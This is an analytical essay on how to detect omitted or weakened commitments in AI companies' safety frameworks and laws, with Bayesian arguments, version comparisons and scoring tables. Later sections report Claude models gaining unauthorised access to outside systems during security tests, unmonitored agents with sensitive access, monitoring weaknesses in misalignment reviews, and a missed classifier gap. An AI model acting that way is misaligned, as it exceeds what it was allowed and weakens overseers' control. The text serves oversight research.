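If researchers know how often a model makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its totals. Suppose a model marks 60% of items absent, and a sample that people coded independently shows that the model catches 90% of true absences and wrongly marks 30% of present items as absent.

Let *p* be the true share of absent items. The items that the model marks absent are 90% of the truly absent ones plus 30% of the rest:

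0.60 = 0.90*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

The corrected share is therefore 50%. For 100 items, the full picture is:

| | Model: absent | Model: present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly absent** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Truly present** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A quarter of the reported omissions (15 of 60) are false absences, and the model missed 5 real ones. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which 20 items the model got wrong. A researcher can report that about half the items are missing, but a person has to check an item before the researcher names a company for omitting it.

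The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the 30% came from a sample with 30 present items, of which the model wrongly marked 9 absent. The true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 48%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 59% down to 29%. With 300 present items in the sample, the corrected share would lie between about 45% and 54%. Checking 300 items takes a lot of work, but a study that compares a dozen companies on 65 criteria has more than enough items to sample.

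The correction can also make a comparison between companies worse. Suppose two companies each omit half the items, and the model detects 90% of the omissions at both. One company writes in dense legal language, so the model wrongly marks 30% of its present items as absent, and the measured omission rate is 60%. The other writes plainly, so the model wrongly marks only 10% of its present items as absent, and the measured rate is 50%.

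A researcher who corrects both figures with the average error rate of 20% gets 57% for the first company and 43% for the second. This correction widens the false gap between them from 10 points to 14. To avoid this, the researcher needs a separate error rate for each company, or at least for each style of document.

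## Comparing successive versions of a policy

If last year's version of a company's policy contains a promise and this year's doesn't, the researcher can quote the missing words. The company once thought the promise belonged there, so it can hardly object that it never agreed to include it, as it could if the researcher had used a reference list from aviation or from its rivals.

The old version serves as the reference list, so the omissions are the items that it covers and the new version doesn't. This method can't find an item that the company left out of both versions, because that item isn't on the list.

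### How to compare two versions

The researcher saves a dated copy of each version, splits two successive versions into clauses, and matches each old clause with the new clause that serves the same purpose. Unmatched old clauses are deletions, unmatched new clauses are additions, and matched clauses with different wording are rewordings. The researcher then codes each change as strengthening, weakening or neutral.

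Pairing clauses across versions is easy to get wrong because software that compares files line by line treats a moved paragraph as a deletion plus an addition. Suppose a company revises a 40-clause policy by removing 3 clauses, moving 5 to an appendix and moving 2 to a separate document. The software marks 10 deletions, but 7 of them (70%) are false absences because the company still publishes those clauses. If the researcher finds the clauses in the appendix, 5 apparent deletions remain, of which 2 (40%) are false. Only someone who knows about the separate document will find those 2 clauses.

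The code should describe what the company has promised, not whether the change was sensible. In May 2025 Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that security measures at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the larger danger. That may be right, but the company now promised protection against fewer people, so the change should be coded as "weaker", with Anthropic's argument recorded in a separate column.

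The code also depends on which earlier version the researcher compares against. In version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic promised most staff only summaries of its risk assessments. In version 3.0 (February 2026), it promised all staff with regular clearance the full, unredacted reports. In version 3.4 (July 2026), it promised the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. The promise in version 3.4 is therefore weaker than the one in version 3.0 but stronger than the one in version 2.2.

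### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not follow its safety procedures. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too.

There was an exception even then. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic might have loosened its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, in October 2024, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge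 the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in that version, but the wider exception is not among them. A researcher who compared only versions 2.2 and 3.0 would conclude that the promise was weakened in February 2026, although part of the weakening had happened sixteen months earlier.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

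In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations. By version 3.4, the wording was "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic describes the April addition as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. "Neutral" seems the right code for this addition, because saying that it may pause doesn't commit Anthropic to anything new.

The pause was only one of many changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. The table codes eight of them.

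| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training until the security standard is met, with an exception | Delay in two competitive situations | Weaker |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended for the industry | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included in the weapons thresholds | No threshold | Weaker |
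| Notice to the US government | Promised if a model needs more than the baseline protections | No such promise | Weaker |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Maintain or improve | Neutral |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | Separate threshold | Stronger |
| Public risk reports | Summaries when a model is released | Full reports every three to six months, including some internal models | Stronger |
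| Outside review of risk assessments | Expert input, with no published review | Published review in some cases | Stronger |

Four codes are weaker and three are stronger, but the tally means little. It would reverse if a coder split the new risk reports into separate rows for timing, contents and scope. It also weights every code equally, although a promise to stop training matters more than most promises to publish something.

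Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for removing nuclear and radiological risks, or cyber operations, which it had previously only monitored. They suggest Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to catastrophe. Its separate compliance document may still cover them. Their comparison does not mention the removal of the promise to notify the US government, which is easy to miss without reading the policy clause by clause.

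A keyword search would miss the change in security, because both versions contain passages about protecting models from the best-resourced attackers. In the old version, Anthropic described its own requirements, while in the new one it describes what "a frontier developer should" be able to show. A coder therefore has to record who is making the promise as well as what it is about.

### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

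The announcement *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* gives three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but even an extensive laboratory trial left the level of danger unclear. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The think tank RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

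Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the main aim was to fix design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect such models from state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

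This put pressure on the people assessing the models. If they declared that a model had crossed a threshold, the policy would require a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the old policy giving the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally.

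Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

Critics believe Anthropic broke a promise. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader reports that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments. Gallagher argues that the requirements were sound but failed because they applied only to Anthropic.

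Anthropic's early statements give the critics some support. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. But when Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it used softer wording, writing that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. These public statements cannot show how binding Anthropic's leaders privately thought the promise was.

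Anthropic made a substantive change when it removed its promise to pause until it reached the highest level of security. That level may be out of reach, but a company can always keep a promise to pause. Karnofsky argues that it would be a bad idea for one company to pause alone, because less careful companies would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments to act. This may be a good reason to change the policy.

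Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their main worry about other companies is that those companies will weaken their promises without also adopting the new risk reports. If they are right about Anthropic, the old policy promised a pause that was unlikely to happen, and deleting that promise made the document more accurate.

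### What OpenAI removed and what it added

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Instead, it would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models.

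A researcher who reads only the framework will record a deletion, but OpenAI still has rules on the subject in its terms of service. The new rules rely on monitoring, which starts once people are using the model, whereas a test before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. The researcher should therefore record both that the subject has moved and that OpenAI no longer promises to test before release.

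An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks just as their models approached them. Someone could test Bogen's concern by checking how close the last models assessed under the old framework came to its persuasion thresholds.

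OpenAI also added a sentence saying that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". A researcher who looks only for missing text will overlook additions like this, which can weaken a policy as much as deletions. Critics such as Gary Marcus said the sentence foreshadowed a race to the bottom. The sentence resembles the exception that Anthropic had widened six months earlier.

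Some experts praised other changes, including clearer risk categories and more attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for particular uses), but was happy overall that OpenAI had updated it.

Anthropic had never included persuasion in its commitments, explaining in a footnote to version 2.2 that it did not yet understand the capability well enough. From May 2025, neither company's framework required persuasion tests, but comparing versions reveals a lost commitment only at OpenAI. Ranking companies by their deletions would therefore favour those that never made a commitment over those that made one early and later removed it. Anthropic deleted the footnote in version 3.0, so readers of that version cannot see that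 the company had considered persuasion and left it out.

### Mission statements and drafts

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its US tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the 2024 statement says only that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The article says that every earlier filing contained "safely", but in the texts it reproduces, the word appears only in the 2022 and 2023 statements. Earlier statements refer to "safe AI technology" instead. The 2024 statement has neither phrase, so the broader finding that OpenAI dropped its reference to safety is still correct.

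The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had described OpenAI's work in every statement from 2016 to 2023. A researcher who searched only for safety words would miss this deletion, which fits the company's restructuring more closely.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar who first noticed the change to OpenAI's mission, believes it signals that profit now comes before safety and will make the boards harder to hold accountable. OpenAI says it rephrased the mission to serve the same goal, and it still mentions safety when it discusses the mission online. A mission shortened to one sentence has to leave out nearly everything, so the missing word is weak evidence about how OpenAI tests its models. But Ebrahim has a point about accountability, because it is hard to hold a board to a goal that its mission omits.

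The article marks deleted words by striking them out, but software that extracts plain text can lose those marks. The old and new words then run together, so a search finds the deleted word "safely" in the 2024 statement. Researchers who use a marked-up comparison should check it against clean copies of both versions.

A draft policy is a poor reference list for finding what a later version omits. According to Gallagher, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, so comparing it with the fuller version of August 2025 mostly shows xAI filling in blanks. Even when a draft contains a firm threshold, the company has only proposed it, so a researcher should not report its removal as a broken promise.

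### Changelogs, trackers and silent edits

A company's own changelog is a good place to start, but it is a summary by the people who made the changes. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 safeguards by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3, the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, writing in the policy's changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. On its web page of updates, Anthropic describes the same revision only as adopting a general commitment to review its thresholds.

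*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) drew attention to the missing promise when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely pointed out that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs. "Quietly" is a little harsh, since Anthropic had published an explanation, but someone who read only the web page would not have known that the promise was gone.

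Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and provides marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, but lists none for version 3.0, its largest revision. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would probably be hard to use because almost every line would be new. Researchers have to match the clauses by meaning instead.

Outside trackers can do some of this work. The best known for AI safety policies is Watchtower, a public dashboard where the Midas Project records changes to companies' policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher uses its entries to separate companies that change their rules from those that ignore or evade them. Comparing versions of a policy can show that its rules changed, but not whether a company ignored or evaded them.

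Another entry concerns Google, which in February 2026 released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied, then that Google had done additional ones. No clause had changed, so the Midas Project needed the test scores and Google's replies to identify a possible violation. As a campaign group, it has more reason to publicise a weakened promise than a strengthened one, so researchers should treat its entries as leads and read both versions of a policy themselves.

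Automated trackers cover more companies but are worse at judging changes. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks terms of service, safety frameworks and other policies across 59 AI platforms and keeps past versions. It labelled a company name change in xAI's terms "high" and a restructuring of Anthropic's usage policy "medium". A safety researcher would have to recode both changes.

If a company edits a web page without announcing it, a researcher can detect the change only with an earlier copy. If a tracker saves the page every 30 days and the company removes a promise for 10 days, the tracker has about a one in three chance of catching the removal. Daily copies would catch it, but only if someone was already saving them. SB 53's rule on publishing changes does not cover a separate voluntary policy, so a company can still edit one without announcing it.

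## When silence in a text is evidence of a gap

A company may keep a promise after deleting it from its policy, or follow a practice for years without writing it down. Careful reading can establish that a passage is missing. How strongly that suggests the practice is missing too depends on how likely the company would be to write about the practice if it followed it, which is harder to find out.

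### From an empty search to a missing practice

Suppose a researcher searches a company's safety framework for any mention of a whistleblower hotline and finds none. The researcher could report that the search found nothing, that the framework does not mention a hotline, or that the company does not have one. These claims need very different evidence, though people often treat them as the same.

To report a search that found nothing, the researcher only has to record the documents and versions searched, the search terms and the date. Anyone can then repeat the search.

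A researcher can report that a framework does not mention a hotline only if the search would have found such a passage. A search can miss the passage if the word list is poor or the text is in a table saved as an image, but reading the whole framework is usually enough to confirm whether it is there.

To report that the company has no hotline, the researcher needs a reason to believe that the document would mention one if it existed. The researcher won't find this reason by rereading the document. The company may have described its hotline only in a staff handbook, where employees would look for it.

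A law can lack a rule that exists elsewhere in the same country. In their survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that Korea's main AI act has no channel for reporting serious incidents, but the country's AI guidelines for the financial sector include one. A researcher who read only the act could correctly report that it has no such channel, but not that Korea has none.

### The argument from silence

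Historians use the term "argument from silence" for inferring that an event did not happen because a text does not mention it. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew analysed such arguments with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018) explains and extends his method.

Let *G* mean that a company lacks the practice (the gap) and *S* that its document does not mention it (the silence). Then

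P(*G* | *S*) = P(*S* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*S* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*S* | not *G*) P(not *G*)].

P(*G*) is the chance of a gap before anyone reads the document. P(*S* | not *G*), or *q*, is how often companies that have the practice leave it out of the document. If the researcher sets P(*G*) at one half and assumes that companies never describe a practice they lack, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + *q*).

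If companies with the practice leave it out 60% of the time, silence raises the chance of a gap from 50% to only 62.5%. If they leave it out 10% of the time, it rises to 91%. The starting chance matters as much as *q*:

| How often companies with the practice leave it out | Chance of a gap, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 53% | 91% |
| 60% | 16% | 62.5% | 94% |
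| 10% | 53% | 91% | 99% |

Even when a document's silence about a practice is strong evidence of a gap, the chance that the company lacks the practice is only about 50% if nearly every company has it. If hardly any company has it, the researcher can be confident that a silent company lacks it too, but had good reason to expect that before reading the document.

McGrew suggests estimating the chance that a text would mention a real event by asking how likely the author was to notice it, how likely the author was to record it once noticed, and how likely that record was to survive and reach us. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate. If each is 0.9, silence raises the chance that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%, so silence is very weak evidence when each answer is only "probably".

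The questions carry over fairly well to company policies. A framework may seem to omit what the security team does because its writers didn't know, because they put it in another document, or because the company redacted the passage or the researcher overlooked it.

A poor search can make silence much weaker evidence of a gap. Suppose 90% of companies that have a practice describe it, but the researcher uses a keyword search that finds only 44% of the relevant documents. The search will then identify only about 40% of the companies with the practice. If the chance of a gap was 50% beforehand, finding nothing with this search raises it to 62%, whereas finding nothing after reading the framework in full would have raised it to 91%.

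An argument from silence is weaker when it relies on someone else's reading of the text. Milstead examines the Victorian critic Walter Cassels's argument that an early bishop, Papias, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own writings are largely lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who does not report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. McGrew's three questions therefore apply to both Papias and Eusebius. If each of the six answers has a probability of 0.95, an even chance that Papias did not know these Gospels rises to 79%, but at 0.6 it barely changes. A journalist makes the same kind of argument by concluding that a company has no hotline because a think tank's summary of its framework does not mention one.

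Silence in several documents is also weaker evidence of a gap than it seems. If a company's framework and its model card both omit a practice, and *q* is 60% for each, the second omission raises the chance of a gap from 62.5% to 74% if the two omissions are independent. If the same lawyer removed the subject from both documents, the chance stays at 62.5%.

### Security details and promises to pause

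A company's motives largely determine how often it fails to mention something it does. Madsen and Yousefi, psychologists at the London School of Economics, note that people commonly take a failure to deny an unflattering claim as a sign that it is true, even though textbooks call arguing from a lack of evidence a fallacy. They suggest that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between its motives, so what the silence means depends on those motives.

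Companies have good reason to withhold security details, because describing how they protect their model weights would help someone trying to steal them. A careful company might omit most of its specific measures, so 60% could well be too low for *q*, and a reader can infer almost nothing from silence.

A thief learns little from a statement like "outside experts test our security every year", and customers would like to read it. A company that does this testing therefore has less reason to keep quiet about it than about other security details, so silence is better evidence of a gap. SB 53 also helps a little, because companies generally have to describe their redactions. If a policy has no passage on a subject and no sign of a redaction, the company probably never wrote one.

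Schwab and colleagues left military and national-security rules out of their survey for a similar reason. Governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

Promises to pause are at the other extreme, because outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if it is public. A private intention among executives to stop if a model proves dangerous does not count. A company that has made such a promise has therefore stated it somewhere, so *q* is close to zero as long as the researcher has looked in the right place.

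Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI gave no conditions for halting development in the frameworks that METR compared. But all four had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below its thresholds. A researcher can therefore say that these frameworks lack a commitment to halt, but not that the companies never made one.

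Nor does a missing promise show what a company would do, since it can pause without having promised to.

### Confirming that a rule does not exist

Legal duties resemble promises to pause, because a duty normally exists only if someone with the authority to impose it has written it down. The main difficulty is searching everywhere it could be written, and Schwab and colleagues centred their method on that search.

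In each jurisdiction they looked for rules on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and counted only those that met certain criteria. A duty to report incidents had to apply to harm as serious as a death, major damage to property or a violation of human rights, and a duty to carry out audits had to specify what the auditor should examine.

Five researchers did the work between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using only primary texts. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a complete search and a review by an outside expert. Otherwise they recorded "coverage uncertain", which meant that the question needed more investigation or a second researcher. Without this second label, a researcher who ran out of time would have had to guess or leave a blank that readers would take for a gap.

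The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and sent written reports to experts on the other seventeen jurisdictions. None of the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well, so they used AI translation for those languages, translated passages back as a check and asked experts to settle discrepancies. They accept that a better-funded or native-language search might find some of what they recorded as absent.

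The search produced 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills containing 382 relevant provisions, along with 205 confirmed absences. Schwab and colleagues describe each absence as a finding about one jurisdiction and one subject, but twenty jurisdictions and four subjects make only 80 pairs, and they report that only about 20 of those are empty. Most of the 205 absences therefore seem to apply to single documents.

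Incident reporting is recorded as absent 78 times, but only ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and two of those, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's. Calling all 78 absences gaps in the law would seriously exaggerate the problem, because one statute can impose a duty that a dozen guidelines omit.

The absences across whole jurisdictions are more informative. South Africa has nothing on any of the four subjects, and in April 2026 its government withdrew the only document that might have covered them, a draft national AI policy. The United Arab Emirates has 32 relevant provisions but none on reporting incidents, so the amount a government publishes is a poor guide to which subjects it covers.

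Schwab and colleagues' main conclusion is that these governments "converge on form, but diverge on force". Most of them address the same subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding ones. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision in force. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and 90 provide for self-assessment. More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not identify anyone who would notice a breach, and 19 of the 27 incident-reporting provisions attach no consequence to failing to report.

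Even careful researchers can overstate an absence. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But in their detailed findings, they list Article 30 of Korea's AI act as a binding evaluation duty that applies to the company that built the model. Readers who stop at the abstract will wrongly believe that no such duty exists outside the EU.

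Some absences are deliberate. India's AI guidelines separate incident reporting from penalties so that companies will report more openly. A checklist with an item for penalties would mark this as an omission, although the drafters considered penalties and decided against them.

An obligation can exist even where there is no law. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, although the guidance is not formally law. In Chile, a consumer agency's recommendation on transparency led shopping websites to identify their chatbots as AI. The researchers admit that they learned all of this only from experts and could not have found it by coding texts.

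### What a policy treats as no problem

A list of four subjects can only reveal gaps in those subjects. Schwab and colleagues built theirs partly from the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this is partly why the EU covers the list best. A researcher needs a different kind of question to find out what everyone has taken for granted.

The political theorist Carol Bacchi calls her approach to policy analysis "What's the problem represented to be?" She argues that every policy proposal implies a view of what is wrong. If a government offers women training courses to get more of them into senior jobs, for example, it implies that women lack skills. Bacchi then asks what this view fails to treat as a problem. In this case, that might be how employers choose whom to promote.

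The if-then rules in many safety frameworks imply that the danger is a capable model without enough protection. They are written as if it were normal for the company to keep building more capable models and for its own staff to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. A framework could include everything in its rivals' frameworks and still contain no defense of those assumptions.

A checklist starts from items that someone expected to find, and two coders should agree on which are missing. Bacchi's method starts from the policy and works back to its assumptions. Because there is no fixed list to score against, two good analysts may reach different answers. Her method also cannot establish that a company lacks a practice, because the company's leaders may have debated those assumptions without publishing anything about them.

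Bacchi's approach is probably most useful before coding begins. A researcher who notices that frameworks take further AI development for granted can add an item to the reference list, such as "explains who decides to train a more capable model, and on what grounds", and code it like any other. Bacchi also wants analysts to question their own assumptions. Doing so with criteria adapted from aviation might reveal the assumption that AI has an acceptable level of risk for a company to manage.

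### What Anthropic withheld from its risk report

An unpublished passage does not always reflect well on a company, though people often assume it would. A recent example is the redacted *Risk Report* that Anthropic published in August 2026 on the dangers of its models, with a long appendix on how it monitors their use inside the company. METR's staff read the internal version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public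 evidence suggested.

A researcher coding the public report would have found a detailed description of monitoring and given it a good mark. The description might be accurate and still give too favourable a picture, because the examples of monitoring going wrong were redacted. Redaction therefore makes both silence and detail harder to interpret.

The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they too were analysing a text, though a fuller one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

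### When the text exists and the practice does not

The calculations so far assumed that companies never describe a practice they lack. Suppose instead that 90% of companies with a safeguard describe it, and that 20% of companies without it describe it too, perhaps because it has stopped working. If half of all companies have the safeguard, 18% of those that describe it will not have it. Somebody who studies only omissions will never check those companies, because their documents look complete.

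Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 risk report. Its policy requires classifiers, programs that filter out dangerous requests, to help protect against chemical and biological misuse. A gap in these classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months, according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

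During those eleven months, a coder would have correctly marked the safeguard as present in the text. No method of reading could have revealed the problem, because Anthropic did not know about it either.

Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among Anthropic's disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the disclosure complicates comparisons between companies, because a rival with the same monitoring lapses and no report would look better.

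### Asking, inspecting and auditing

The easiest way to check whether an omission reflects a real gap is to ask the company. A direct question rules out some innocent reasons for leaving a practice out, such as having described it elsewhere. Suppose half of companies have a hotline, and those that do omit it from their frameworks 60% of the time and ignore a questionnaire about it 30% of the time. Suppose also that companies without a hotline never mention one and never answer the questionnaire. If omitting the hotline and ignoring the questionnaire are independent among companies that have one, a company that does both has an 85% chance of having no hotline, compared with 62.5% based on the framework alone.

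A company can also falsely answer yes, so it is better to ask for something checkable, such as the date the hotline opened or the policy that set it up.

Assessors inside a company can check directly whether a silence in its documents reflects a gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers can then tell whether a silence in the report might be hiding something that matters.

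Greater access can change an assessor's conclusions. METR wrote *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

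Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic cannot veto the resulting reports but can require narrow redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Ties that close might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

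These objections are stronger against METR as a regulator than as a source of information. METR cannot make Anthropic fix its monitoring, but it did publish an unflattering judgement of that monitoring when Anthropic could have blocked publication. Readers learned more from that judgement than they could have from the public report. The objection about independence is harder to answer, because an outsider cannot tell what a less friendly assessor would have noticed.

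Auditors have the narrower job of comparing a company's records with a stated requirement. Audits therefore work well for checking exact promises, such as a promise to run a test every six months. They are less useful where the framework has no rule, because the auditor has nothing to compare the records with. A company could pass an audit even if its policy requires very little.

### Searching the records of what went wrong

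Incident records can reveal that a safeguard is missing even when every document describes it as present. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error it was on the open internet. Anyone who read only the instructions would have recorded the tests as offline.

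Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows how hard it is to confirm an absence, even with full access to the records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a good test of a search, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

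Most outsiders have no transcripts and must rely on the incidents that companies report. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, no model provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident, and no binding rule covers near misses. In the non-EU jurisdictions, a lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since a company could lawfully have withheld one.

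## What comparisons of company safety frameworks have found

Three organisations regularly compare companies' safety frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores them against a fixed list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade them as part of a wider assessment of each company. METR describes what the frameworks contain but doesn't score them.

SaferAI and the Institute agree on most of the ranking and on several weaknesses. But the Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, and METR's list is a better check on their findings.

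### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI published its first ratings in 2024 and released ratings on its 65 criteria in July 2025. That month, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described AI companies as "nowhere near having strong risk management practices". Stelling and colleagues have since published the full method and scores, which use frameworks from before Anthropic overhauled its policy in February 2026. SaferAI has updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

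The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and the thresholds at which it acts. Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it checks that they work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge or audit them.

A framework gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. A framework that says "we may" scores lower than one that says "we will". On a few criteria, a company can score well in either of two ways, for instance by testing its safeguards thoroughly itself or by having outsiders do it.

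| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
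| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
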